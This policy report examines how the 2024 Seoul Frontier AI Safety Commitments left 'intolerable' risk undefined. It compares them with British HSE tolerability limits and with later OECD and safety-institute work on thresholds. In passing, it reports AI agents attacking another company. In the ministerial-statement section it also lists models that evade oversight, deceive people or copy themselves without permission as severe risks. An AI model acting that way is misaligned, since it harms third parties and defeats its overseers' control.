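# The undefined notion of intolerable risk in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

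## How a level of risk comes to be called intolerable

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024 at an international summit in South Korea. They concern "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks from its models, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". The commitments do not define "intolerable", so each company had to decide for itself how much risk that meant.

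British safety regulators have used the terms "tolerable" and "intolerable" risk, with numerical figures, since 1988. Their experience is a useful comparison because there is a public record of who chose the figures, why, and what happens to an activity that exceeds them. The shared word is not evidence that the drafters in Seoul borrowed it from British regulation.

### Risk, thresholds and residual risk

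*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. In its example, which uses an illustrative figure, a company that deploys a model accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will use the model's instructions to acquire a biological weapon.

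Suppose this means one extra chance in 10,000 each year, and that an attack with the weapon would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, the same as for a machine that kills one person every year, yet few people would regard the two as equivalent. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, argued in the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that a single quantity can never express a risk, because the probability and the event must both be specified. It also observed that people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths.

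A threshold is a limit that a company or regulator sets in advance, along with the response if a model crosses it. In the biological weapon example, the developer could write a capability threshold, which describes something the model can do, such as "the model can guide a person with basic laboratory training through the production of a dangerous virus". The developer can test for this by giving the model tasks. Or it could write a risk threshold, which states a probability of a given amount of harm, such as "the model may not raise the yearly chance of an attack killing 10,000 people by more than one in 100,000". To apply the risk threshold, someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model improves their chances compared with the tools they already have (its "uplift"). Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable.

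A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of the harm. The developer might train the model to refuse questions about pathogens, or guard the model's files against theft. If these measures cut the extra chance of an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000, the residual risk is one in 200,000. That is below the risk threshold, so the developer may release the model. But the model still has the underlying capability, so the calculation depends on the safeguards withstanding people who try to defeat them.

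This does not settle where the threshold should be. The one in 100,000 above is an invented figure, and a developer could just as easily have written one in 1,000.

### The three British bands

HSE's answer was to divide risks into three bands, which it set out for industry in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

The top band is the "unacceptable" region, called "intolerable" in the earlier nuclear document. HSE would rule out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can modify it to reduce the risk or "exceptional reasons" justify keeping it. Even the strictest category in the British scheme therefore allows some discretion.

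People tolerate risks in the middle band in return for benefits such as employment or electricity. The operator must assess these risks properly, review them periodically and keep them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law, this means an employer must pay for a safety measure unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE expects more effort as the risk grows, and just below the limit of tolerability it expects considerable effort even for a marginal reduction. Tolerating a risk differs from accepting it, which means being prepared to take it more or less as it stands. A tolerated risk stays under review, and the operator keeps reducing it where possible.

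HSE calls the lowest band "broadly acceptable". The risks in it resemble those that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually ask for further measures to reduce them, but the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

The bands in this scheme rest on different moral ideas. The top band rests on what HSE calls an equity-based criterion, the premise that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. The two lower bands rest mainly on a comparison of costs and benefits. HSE did not want to rely on that comparison alone, because it places no upper bound on risk. In its view, society refuses some risks because the harm is too likely, and others because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". HSE also acknowledged the standard complaint that equity-based limits can, in practice, push regulators towards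 worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, leading them to overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs.

### Where the numbers came from

The bands originated in a dispute over Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the Central Electricity Generating Board applied to build on the Suffolk coast in the early 1980s. Sir Frank Layfield conducted the public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 and presented his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, in December 1986. He recommended that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power stations, and he wanted the evaluation to be based on public opinion. HSE later recalled that this was a new attitude. Until then, mostly experts had discussed industrial risk, and many of them thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public.

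HSE published its first version on 4 February 1988. Hansard (1988) records that a minister described it to the House of Lords as a contribution to public discussion. HSE invited comments, which its governing commission published that November. A second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely. A working group under HSE's director general, J D Rimington, produced the 1992 revision. The group's outside members included an Oxford psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the head of the National Radiological Protection Board.

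The revision explains how HSE chose each limit on the risk to an individual. For workers, HSE considered a risk of death intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year, because that was roughly the most that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots and divers, ran higher risks. HSE judged that the limit for members of the public living near a hazardous plant had to be at least ten times stricter, and set it at 1 in 10,000 a year. It noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

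The boundary of the broadly acceptable band, 1 in a million a year, came from a comparison with everyday behaviour. It is roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not cause people to change how they live. HSE later also compared it with a person's total risk of death, which is around 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime.

These figures are based on comparisons with risks people already tolerate and a judgement that the public deserves ten times the protection of workers, not on a theory of how much risk is right. People who looked at the same evidence proposed other figures. Michael Barnes QC, who conducted the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that number as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it judged that designers could broadly achieve it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large industrial plants in general.

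Accidents that kill many people at once required a separate criterion, because a plant that poses only a small risk to each neighbour can still cause a catastrophe. HSE proposed to treat the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The precedent was Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical installations on the Thames. After HSE surveyed the danger to the surrounding population, the operators made improvements and Parliament discussed the reports, ministers deemed the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed the limit.

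This figure has the clearest political authority of all the British figures, but the harm it counts is loosely defined. In the nuclear document, HSE had applied the same 1 in 5,000 to an accident causing more than 1,500 "casualties", a word that can include the injured. HSE also warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

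HSE wrote that its limits "rarely bite", partly because it had derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. HSE has also acted on a risk in the broadly acceptable band. Gas in the home killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but HSE took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their tenants in danger.

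Some risks have been judged intolerable without a numerical threshold. Regulations in 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that easily turns from solid to vapour, because nobody could be confident of controlling workers' exposure to it. HSE also allows for a risk to be judged intolerable when experts consider the controls adequate but society, through its democratic processes, does not.

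Koessler and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets that limit would have about three chances in a million of such a failure each year. This is much lower than HSE's individual limits, but those apply to the death of a person rather than the failure of an aircraft. A threshold is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which event the probability refers to and over what period.

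HSE described its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted "with commonsense" and adapted where public concerns require it. The criteria explain how HSE reaches its own decisions and are not instructions to companies. HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. HSE says that its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. The same concept is central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites.

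### Thresholds for AI before Seoul

Official guidance on AI discussed risk thresholds seven months before the Seoul summit. The British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The document surveys practices that some developers already followed or researchers had proposed. Its section on "responsible capability scaling" describes how a developer might set "risk thresholds" before building or releasing a model.

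The developer would first name the outcomes it wants to avoid, such as a significant increase in cyberattacks or fraud, and link them to dangerous capabilities a model might show. It would then write down observations specific and testable enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. Lower "buffer" thresholds would trigger action early and reduce the danger of overshooting the main ones. At each threshold the developer would commit to particular mitigations, assess the risk that remained with them in place, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were missing. The UK government conceded that the science of testing AI models was too young for any set of observations to detect every risk reliably.

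What the government called a risk threshold therefore started from an amount of harm, as a risk threshold in the strict sense does, but in practice depended largely on tests of capability. The guidance gives no figure for harm. It mentions ALARP as one example of a criterion for accepting residual risk. In HSE's scheme, ALARP applies below a limit that the regulator has already set. Without that limit, it would allow a very large risk if reducing it further cost far too much. The task of setting an upper limit for AI fell to the developers.

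The government suggested that developers consult outsiders, including public authorities, when setting their thresholds, because the risks fall on society at large. But it offered the document as a "potential menu" and mandated nothing in it. It wrote that developers would be "best placed to determine their applicability".

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy already paired specific model capabilities with specific safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published policies before the Seoul summit. Koessler and colleagues reviewed the field in June 2024 and found that the thresholds companies had defined were based on capabilities, and that it was unclear whether these kept risk to an acceptable level. Companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

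The closest thing to such a limit that Koessler and colleagues found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with an application carrying a material risk of harm only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". They called this a very vague risk threshold. By HSE's standards it belongs to the middle band, where benefits can justify a risk, and it doesn't set a level of risk that Google would refuse regardless of the benefit.

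## What the Seoul text required in May 2024 and what it left open

### Signatories and legal status

The UK and South Korea, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments on its first day. Nine of the sixteen companies listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer at the time, is not among the twenty. According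 to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments with similar language in December 2024.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which gave the original signatories almost nine months. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists three signatories that had already released detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other thirteen had yet to write theirs, and the Seoul text was in effect their specification.

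The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator checks compliance or imposes penalties. The companies instead promised to maintain internal accountability and to assign the necessary roles and resources. There was already reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test models before release, but three had reportedly not yet given it access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary promises were enough and when mandatory ones would follow, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

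The position had changed little a year later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Clark (2025) said that the government expected signatories to "stand by their agreements" and that AISI was discussing implementation with developers. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the UK Parliament published a letter asking the government whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

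### The main provisions

The text, a copy of which is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few footnotes. Paragraph I commits companies to assess risks across the life of a model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

Under Paragraph II, companies will set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They will also assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is. The rest of the paragraph uses the weaker verb "should". Companies should define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. Companies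 should also explain how they decided on the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

A footnote lets companies define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other relevant factors. Koessler and colleagues take "estimates of risk" to mean risk thresholds.

Four companies worried about cyberattacks on a power grid could use these options to write very different thresholds. One might write "the model can break into grid control software without expert help". Another might write "the model adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a national blackout". A third might define its threshold by a safeguard, such as a filter that must stop 99% of harmful requests. The fourth might use a deployment decision, such as publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make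 up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run or alter it). The footnote allows all four, but an outsider could not rank them by strictness.

Paragraphs III to V cover what companies commit to do once they have set thresholds. They will explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds, including changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights. They will also set out how they intend to respond if a model's risks reach a threshold, and will continue to develop and deploy the model only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They will keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments, including their ability to define thresholds, and will take account of emerging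 best practice, international standards and science.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the promise not to deploy as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But the company itself chooses the threshold that triggers the promise and assesses whether it has been met.

The public has limited ability to check that assessment. Under paragraph VII, companies will be transparent about how they implement the other commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides whether this exception applies. It should still share more detail with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits companies to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil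 society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by stating that it had involved none of them.

The preamble also allows companies' approaches to change. Because the science is developing, they "may evolve", provided that the companies give their reasons in public updates. This applies to the approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which, read literally, include the promise not to deploy as well as the thresholds. Only the three broad outcomes listed above those paragraphs, such as managing risks "effectively", stay fixed. A company whose new model crosses a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and proceed. Sometimes this would be right, for example if better evidence showed that the original threshold was mistaken. But the text sets no standard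 for what counts as a good reason, and it doesn't prevent a company from moving a threshold just as a model approaches it.

### No level of risk

The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides, and early readers interpreted it differently. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), added "by it" to its paraphrase, meaning by the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described "agreed-upon thresholds" that the companies would define with governments and others before the Paris summit. Its heading, "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France", could easily have led readers to expect a single negotiated set.

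The text supports the Freshfields reading. Companies "will" set out the thresholds, and governments only provide input where appropriate. The text does not require governments to agree with the thresholds or companies to agree with one another.

The phrase "would be deemed" also leaves open whose judgment counts. A company might take it to mean what its own directors would refuse to accept, or it might try to predict what society would refuse. These readings call for different evidence, since the second would require the company to find out what the public thinks, as Layfield wanted for nuclear power stations after the Sizewell inquiry. AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a call for papers issued some months after the summit, refers to thresholds above which AI systems would impose intolerable risk "on society", which identifies who bears the risk but not who judges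 it.

The text also specifies no probability or amount of harm. A company could have complied by setting its limit at a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of 10,000 deaths, or at a chance of one in a million. It could also have complied without naming a figure, since the footnote makes estimates of risk optional. Unlike the Seoul text, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the published frameworks, includes a criterion that a company state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity, and keep this separate from the indicators it measures in its models.

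The text also does not define "severe", and companies committed to set thresholds only for severe risks. A company that does not consider a risk severe therefore does not have to decide how much of it would be intolerable.

### No list of dangers

Paragraph II does not list any risk domains. Paragraph I refers to "foreseeable use and misuse", and the preamble lists existing good practices that touch on severe and novel threats, the theft of model weights, AI-generated audio and images, and "societal risks". Neither passage obliges a company to set a threshold for a particular danger. Ministers named biological and chemical weapons in a separate statement the next day, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records, but the companies did not sign that statement.

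The endorsements that the UK government published with the announcement show how differently people understood the subject. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt models that present "extreme risks". Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wrote about risk thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control". Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said "the most pressing concerns" were misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. He wanted to consider all risks but prioritize those "most likely to create problems".

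Gomez puts likelihood first, but the thresholds in paragraph II concern severity. Bias in a hiring tool is common and harms many people gradually, while a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help is improbable but could kill millions. A framework built around the first kind of harm might contain no threshold for the second, and the company could still say that it had addressed the severe risks as it saw them. Its promise not to deploy would then not cover the pandemic, because the promise applies only where a threshold exists.

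One argument for leaving the list open is that any list written in May 2024 would have reflected what researchers feared then, and companies might have treated it as complete. A short mandatory minimum with room for additions would have avoided this problem, but the text does not include one.

### No standard of justification

Companies must explain "how thresholds were decided upon", but a description of the procedure would satisfy this requirement. A company could report that its safety team drafted the thresholds, outside experts commented and the board approved them, without giving any reason to think the thresholds are in the right place. HSE defended its limit for workers by comparing it with the risks that workers already accepted, which gave critics much more to dispute than an account of procedure would.

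The duty to give specific examples of intolerable situations may be more demanding, because a company has to judge a particular case to give one. But how much an example clarifies the threshold depends on the case the company picks. Everyone would agree that a model poses an intolerable risk if it walks an untrained person through making a pandemic virus, but that example does not help to decide about a model that saves a trained virologist two weeks of work. To locate the threshold, a company would need to describe both barely tolerable and barely intolerable situations, and the text requires examples only of intolerable ones.

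AISI treated the matter as unresolved. In its call for papers, it asked how to validate the thresholds in safety frameworks and assess whether they are adequate.

### The constraints that did exist

The duty to seek input limits the companies' discretion and gives governments a chance to object before a threshold is final. But the text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Zhipu.ai would therefore consult the Chinese government and OpenAI the US government, while other countries where people use the models, or might suffer from their misuse, have no guaranteed role. The words "as appropriate" weaken the duty further, because they let the company decide when to consult.

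Alignment with international agreements also rules out some positions. The text names no agreements, but the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons are the obvious candidates. A company could hardly claim to align with them while tolerating a model built to design nerve agents for sale. However, these treaties do not specify how much help a general-purpose model may accidentally give to someone who wants to make such weapons.

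The most useful constraint is the last sentence of the footnote on thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This rules out untestable thresholds such as "our models must not be dangerous", but it does not require that an outsider be able to do the test.

This constraint probably also influenced the kind of threshold companies chose. Testing a capability is easier than estimating the probability of harm, so a company that wants a testable threshold has a reason to write a capability threshold, even though it doesn't specify how much harm is too much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the companies' frameworks as industry-led attempts to define capability thresholds that would trigger mitigations such as pauses in deployment or stronger information security.

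### A conflict between paragraphs II and IV

Paragraphs II and IV use the same thresholds for two purposes. In paragraph II, a threshold marks the point at which a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a model can cross it and still be acceptable if the company mitigates the risk adequately. In paragraph IV, the company may proceed only if the residual risk stays below the threshold.

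With a risk threshold, the two paragraphs fit together. Take the company whose limit is an added yearly chance of one in 10,000 of a national blackout. It estimates that its new model, released without safeguards, would add one in 2,000. This is five times the limit, so under paragraph II the risk would be intolerable unless mitigated. The company then restricts the model to customers whose identity it has checked and filters their requests. It estimates that these measures would stop 95% of the attacks the model would otherwise make possible, which leaves a twentieth of the original risk:

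1/2,000 × 0.05 = 1/40,000

The residual risk is a quarter of the limit, so under paragraph IV the company may deploy. It has estimated the same quantity before and after mitigation and compared both estimates with the same limit. This procedure makes sense even if the estimates are poor.

The company whose threshold is "the model can break into grid control software without expert help" finds in testing that its model can do this. The model has crossed the threshold, so the company must mitigate. It applies the same identity checks and filters, then has to determine under paragraph IV whether the residual risk is below the threshold. These measures lower the risk by limiting how many people can use the ability, but the threshold describes the ability itself, which the model still has.

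The company could conclude that it must not deploy the model, however good the safeguards, because the model remains above the threshold. The words "unless adequately mitigated" in paragraph II would then be pointless, because no restriction on access could be adequate. Or the company could conclude that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. It would then be relying on a level of residual risk that it considers acceptable, which its capability threshold does not state. The text does not explicitly require the company to publish that level.

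A company has some ways around the problem. It could remove the ability itself, for instance by training a new model without the relevant data, and then test again. Teaching a model to refuse requests, by contrast, may leave the ability in place. The text also refers to a "model or system", so a company could write its threshold about the whole product as customers use it, such as "a customer can use our service to break into grid control software". Filters and identity checks do affect whether the product meets that threshold. But such a threshold would miss the danger from theft, since a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the filters.

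*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that, in practice, developers' frameworks commonly require a capability test before mitigation and an analysis of residual risk or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) afterwards. This solves the procedural problem, because the capability threshold only triggers mitigation and a separate judgement decides whether the mitigation suffices. But the missing level of risk must then be settled in that second judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on safeguards and risk management, observes that risk thresholds often remain implicit, visible only in a company's decisions to restrict access, increase monitoring or delay a release.

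### First reactions

Most of the reactions in the UK government's press release were favourable, but some described a stronger agreement than the one the companies had signed. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate mitigation, and was pleased that many parties had agreed to set out such lines. The companies had agreed that each would draw its own red lines. Yi Zeng asked for thresholds to be "interoperable", so that safety measures in one place would also protect people elsewhere. Paragraph II does not require this, although the duty to take account of international standards could lead companies towards it.

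Others valued the looseness. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield welcomed flexibility to change "as the landscape evolves". Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expected the commitments to speed up shared standards and to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Whether the public can judge this depends on what the frameworks contain. Safety depends on where each company has placed its thresholds and whether its mitigations are sufficient, and a checklist of which companies have complied with which paragraphs cannot show either.

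Bengio supported the commitments but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, was more critical, telling Infosecurity Magazine that the announcement felt like "a classic case of empty promises". He complained that principles such as "secure, trustworthy, ethical" were vague and remote from the harmful uses already occurring. His criticism fits the document's general tone better than its thresholds paragraph, which does create a specific duty to publish something. Freshfields acknowledged criticism of the voluntary approach but noted that such commitments have long been used to govern new technologies, and considered it significant that both American and Chinese companies had signed.

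### Why the definition was missing

The drafters do not appear to have published their reasons for leaving the level open. The best evidence is the text's reference to "the evolving state of the science" and what the British hosts did afterwards. In September 2024, the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) invited ideas on methods for setting risk thresholds, to be discussed at a conference that November. AISI, which organised the conference with GovAI, called the commitments "only the first step" and wrote that the science of AI safety was young. It asked participants, "Who should set thresholds and why?" GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) concluded that setting such thresholds well is a considerable challenge that will probably need significant scientific study.

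Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to leave a number out of the text, but a weaker reason to leave out who should choose one. HSE faced similar doubts about its figures and published limits anyway. Better tests of AI models would not settle whether a company, a regulator or a parliament should decide how much danger the public must bear, because that is a political question.

The hosts' views on this point are easier to find. In *Our First Year*, an article from November 2024, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that AI companies are "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". They also described work with industry, academia and other governments to develop specific thresholds, following the ministers' statement. They evidently did not see company responsibility as a reason for governments to stay out of setting thresholds.

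Another possible explanation, inferred from the companies' existing policies, is that the looser wording allowed all sixteen to sign. The three signatories that already had detailed policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had built them around capabilities, and the footnote lists model capabilities first among the permitted ways of defining a threshold. If the text had required a stated probability of harm, these three would have had to rewrite their policies, and the other thirteen would have had to produce estimates that specialists considered unreliable.

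## The promise by governments to set shared thresholds

### What ministers undertook

The day after the companies made their commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They stated "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025.

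Agreeing that a risk is severe does not settle whether it is intolerable. Suppose governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once it can guide a person with basic laboratory training through the production of a dangerous virus. Two companies have such models, and without safeguards each model would add one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. One company's safeguards reduce this to one in 200,000, the other's only to one in 15,000. The agreed threshold would establish that both companies need safeguards, but not whether either has enough. To decide that, someone would have to set the highest residual risk that the public should bear, which the ministers did not promise to do.

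A definition of severity would still have filled a gap in the companies' text, which left each company to decide which risks were severe enough to need a threshold. It might also have influenced the companies, because their thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements that their home governments had joined. The home governments of fifteen of the sixteen companies supported the ministerial statement. China, the home of Zhipu.ai, did not sign it. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China was present at the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreements. The companies also could not wait to see what governments decided, because they had to publish their frameworks by the same summit for which governments hoped to have proposals.

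Unlike the companies, the ministers gave examples of severe risks. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers did not mention cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological weapons, or say how much assistance counts as meaningful. A threshold would have to fall somewhere between explaining textbook chemistry to someone trying to make a chemical weapon, which helps a little, and finding the errors in their procedure, which helps a lot.

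Descriptions of the promise were often firmer than its wording. The UK government announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers had not called the thresholds themselves "shared". Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, distinguished the governments' task from the companies'. She said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* described the governments' thresholds as points where risk would be "unacceptable" without safeguards, but said the statement lacked specificity. On a strict reading, the ministers could have kept the promise by considering a proposal and rejecting it.

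### The OECD's consultation

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a public consultation on thresholds on 26 July 2024. The announcement, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, cited the Seoul promises of both companies and governments. It also reported that some critics thought existing limits on "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model, were somewhat arbitrary. Others pointed out that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary thresholds.

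The OECD asked six open-ended questions about useful publications, the merits of compute thresholds, alternatives to them, methods for setting thresholds, what to require of systems that exceed them, and any other considerations. It did not directly ask how much risk the public should have to accept.

The OECD extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October, and 45 people took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results together with those of a separate expert survey. Compute was the main topic of the responses. Twenty-five participants called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted to use compute thresholds only alongside other kinds. Nineteen discussed thresholds based on capabilities and the mitigations to match them, 14 discussed how a system is used and how widely, and 13 discussed thresholds based on the probability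 and severity of harm. One participant objected to this last kind on the grounds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

On method, 12 participants recommended expert assessment, ten recommended working through possible scenarios and eight recommended consulting the public. Only one called for coordinated global harmonisation, which was the purpose of the ministers' promise. The counts show which arguments were in circulation, but a self-selected group of 45 can't show what the public thinks. Most of the arguments concerned what to measure rather than where the limit should lie.

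The OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed the preliminary results on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's (2025) summary, some members questioned whether thresholds were the right tool. They thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises substantially above a certain value, as with speed limits, but might not suit other cases. Some experts distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study empirically, from the tolerance for risk, which is a normative choice.

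At the same meeting, the group considered a project for 2025 to identify AI red lines in high-risk industries that would be "technically achievable and politically feasible". One expert called the project timely but warned that bans could restrict useful applications. Participants instead settled on writing scenarios of how AI might develop and affect particular sectors, which they saw as the group's comparative advantage.

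### The network of safety institutes

Several governments had by then set up institutes like the UK's AISI to test advanced models. Their joint network first met that month in San Francisco, in what the US Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* described as a technical-level working meeting. On 20 November the network issued its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), which lists six qualities of a good assessment: actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

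The first of these comes closest to the ministers' task. The institutes wrote that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance", so that a given level of risk leads to a particular set of mitigations, and that example scenarios could illustrate when a system would reach the limit. They did not define a tolerance, and each member remained free to adapt its own assessments and trade-offs between risk and benefit. Two institutes could therefore run the same tests on a model, agree on how much danger it adds, and still advise their governments differently about whether to allow it.

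A few days earlier, Ilott and Leung had set out the larger aim of getting the international community to agree in advance which harms it was concerned about and which methods could detect them. They described the capabilities named in Seoul as a step towards defining "tomorrow's red lines". The institutes' joint statement made some progress on methods but did not add to the ministers' list of harms or make it more precise.

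### The Paris session on thresholds

In its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asked governments to adopt interim thresholds in Paris, even if the science was immature, and to commit to updating them. It argued that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public better than waiting. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had taken a similar approach to nuclear power in 1988.

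The OECD and AISI held a two-hour panel event at a university outside Paris on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), describes it as an official side event. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" and the second covered how to set them in practice. The speakers came from AISI, the EU's AI Office, the OECD's nuclear agency, Google DeepMind, Meta, an industry association, two AI organisations outside the large developers, and an aerospace engineering department. No minister was on the programme, and the organisers aimed to promote a shared understanding, not to adopt a text.

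AISI and the OECD later published an account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Participants compared AI with aviation and nuclear power, where regulators state acceptable risk as a probability. Some thought the comparison misleading, because frontier models change constantly, have many uses and have produced little data on past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. HSE's experience only partly supports this reply. Its limits relied on engineers' estimates of how often a reactor would fail, and such estimates are much weaker for AI models.

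Participants found it easier to discuss capability thresholds, which both governments and developers can check. They had no settled way to translate between capabilities and levels of risk. A government would need one if it started from a tolerable amount of harm and wanted to tell developers what to test for.

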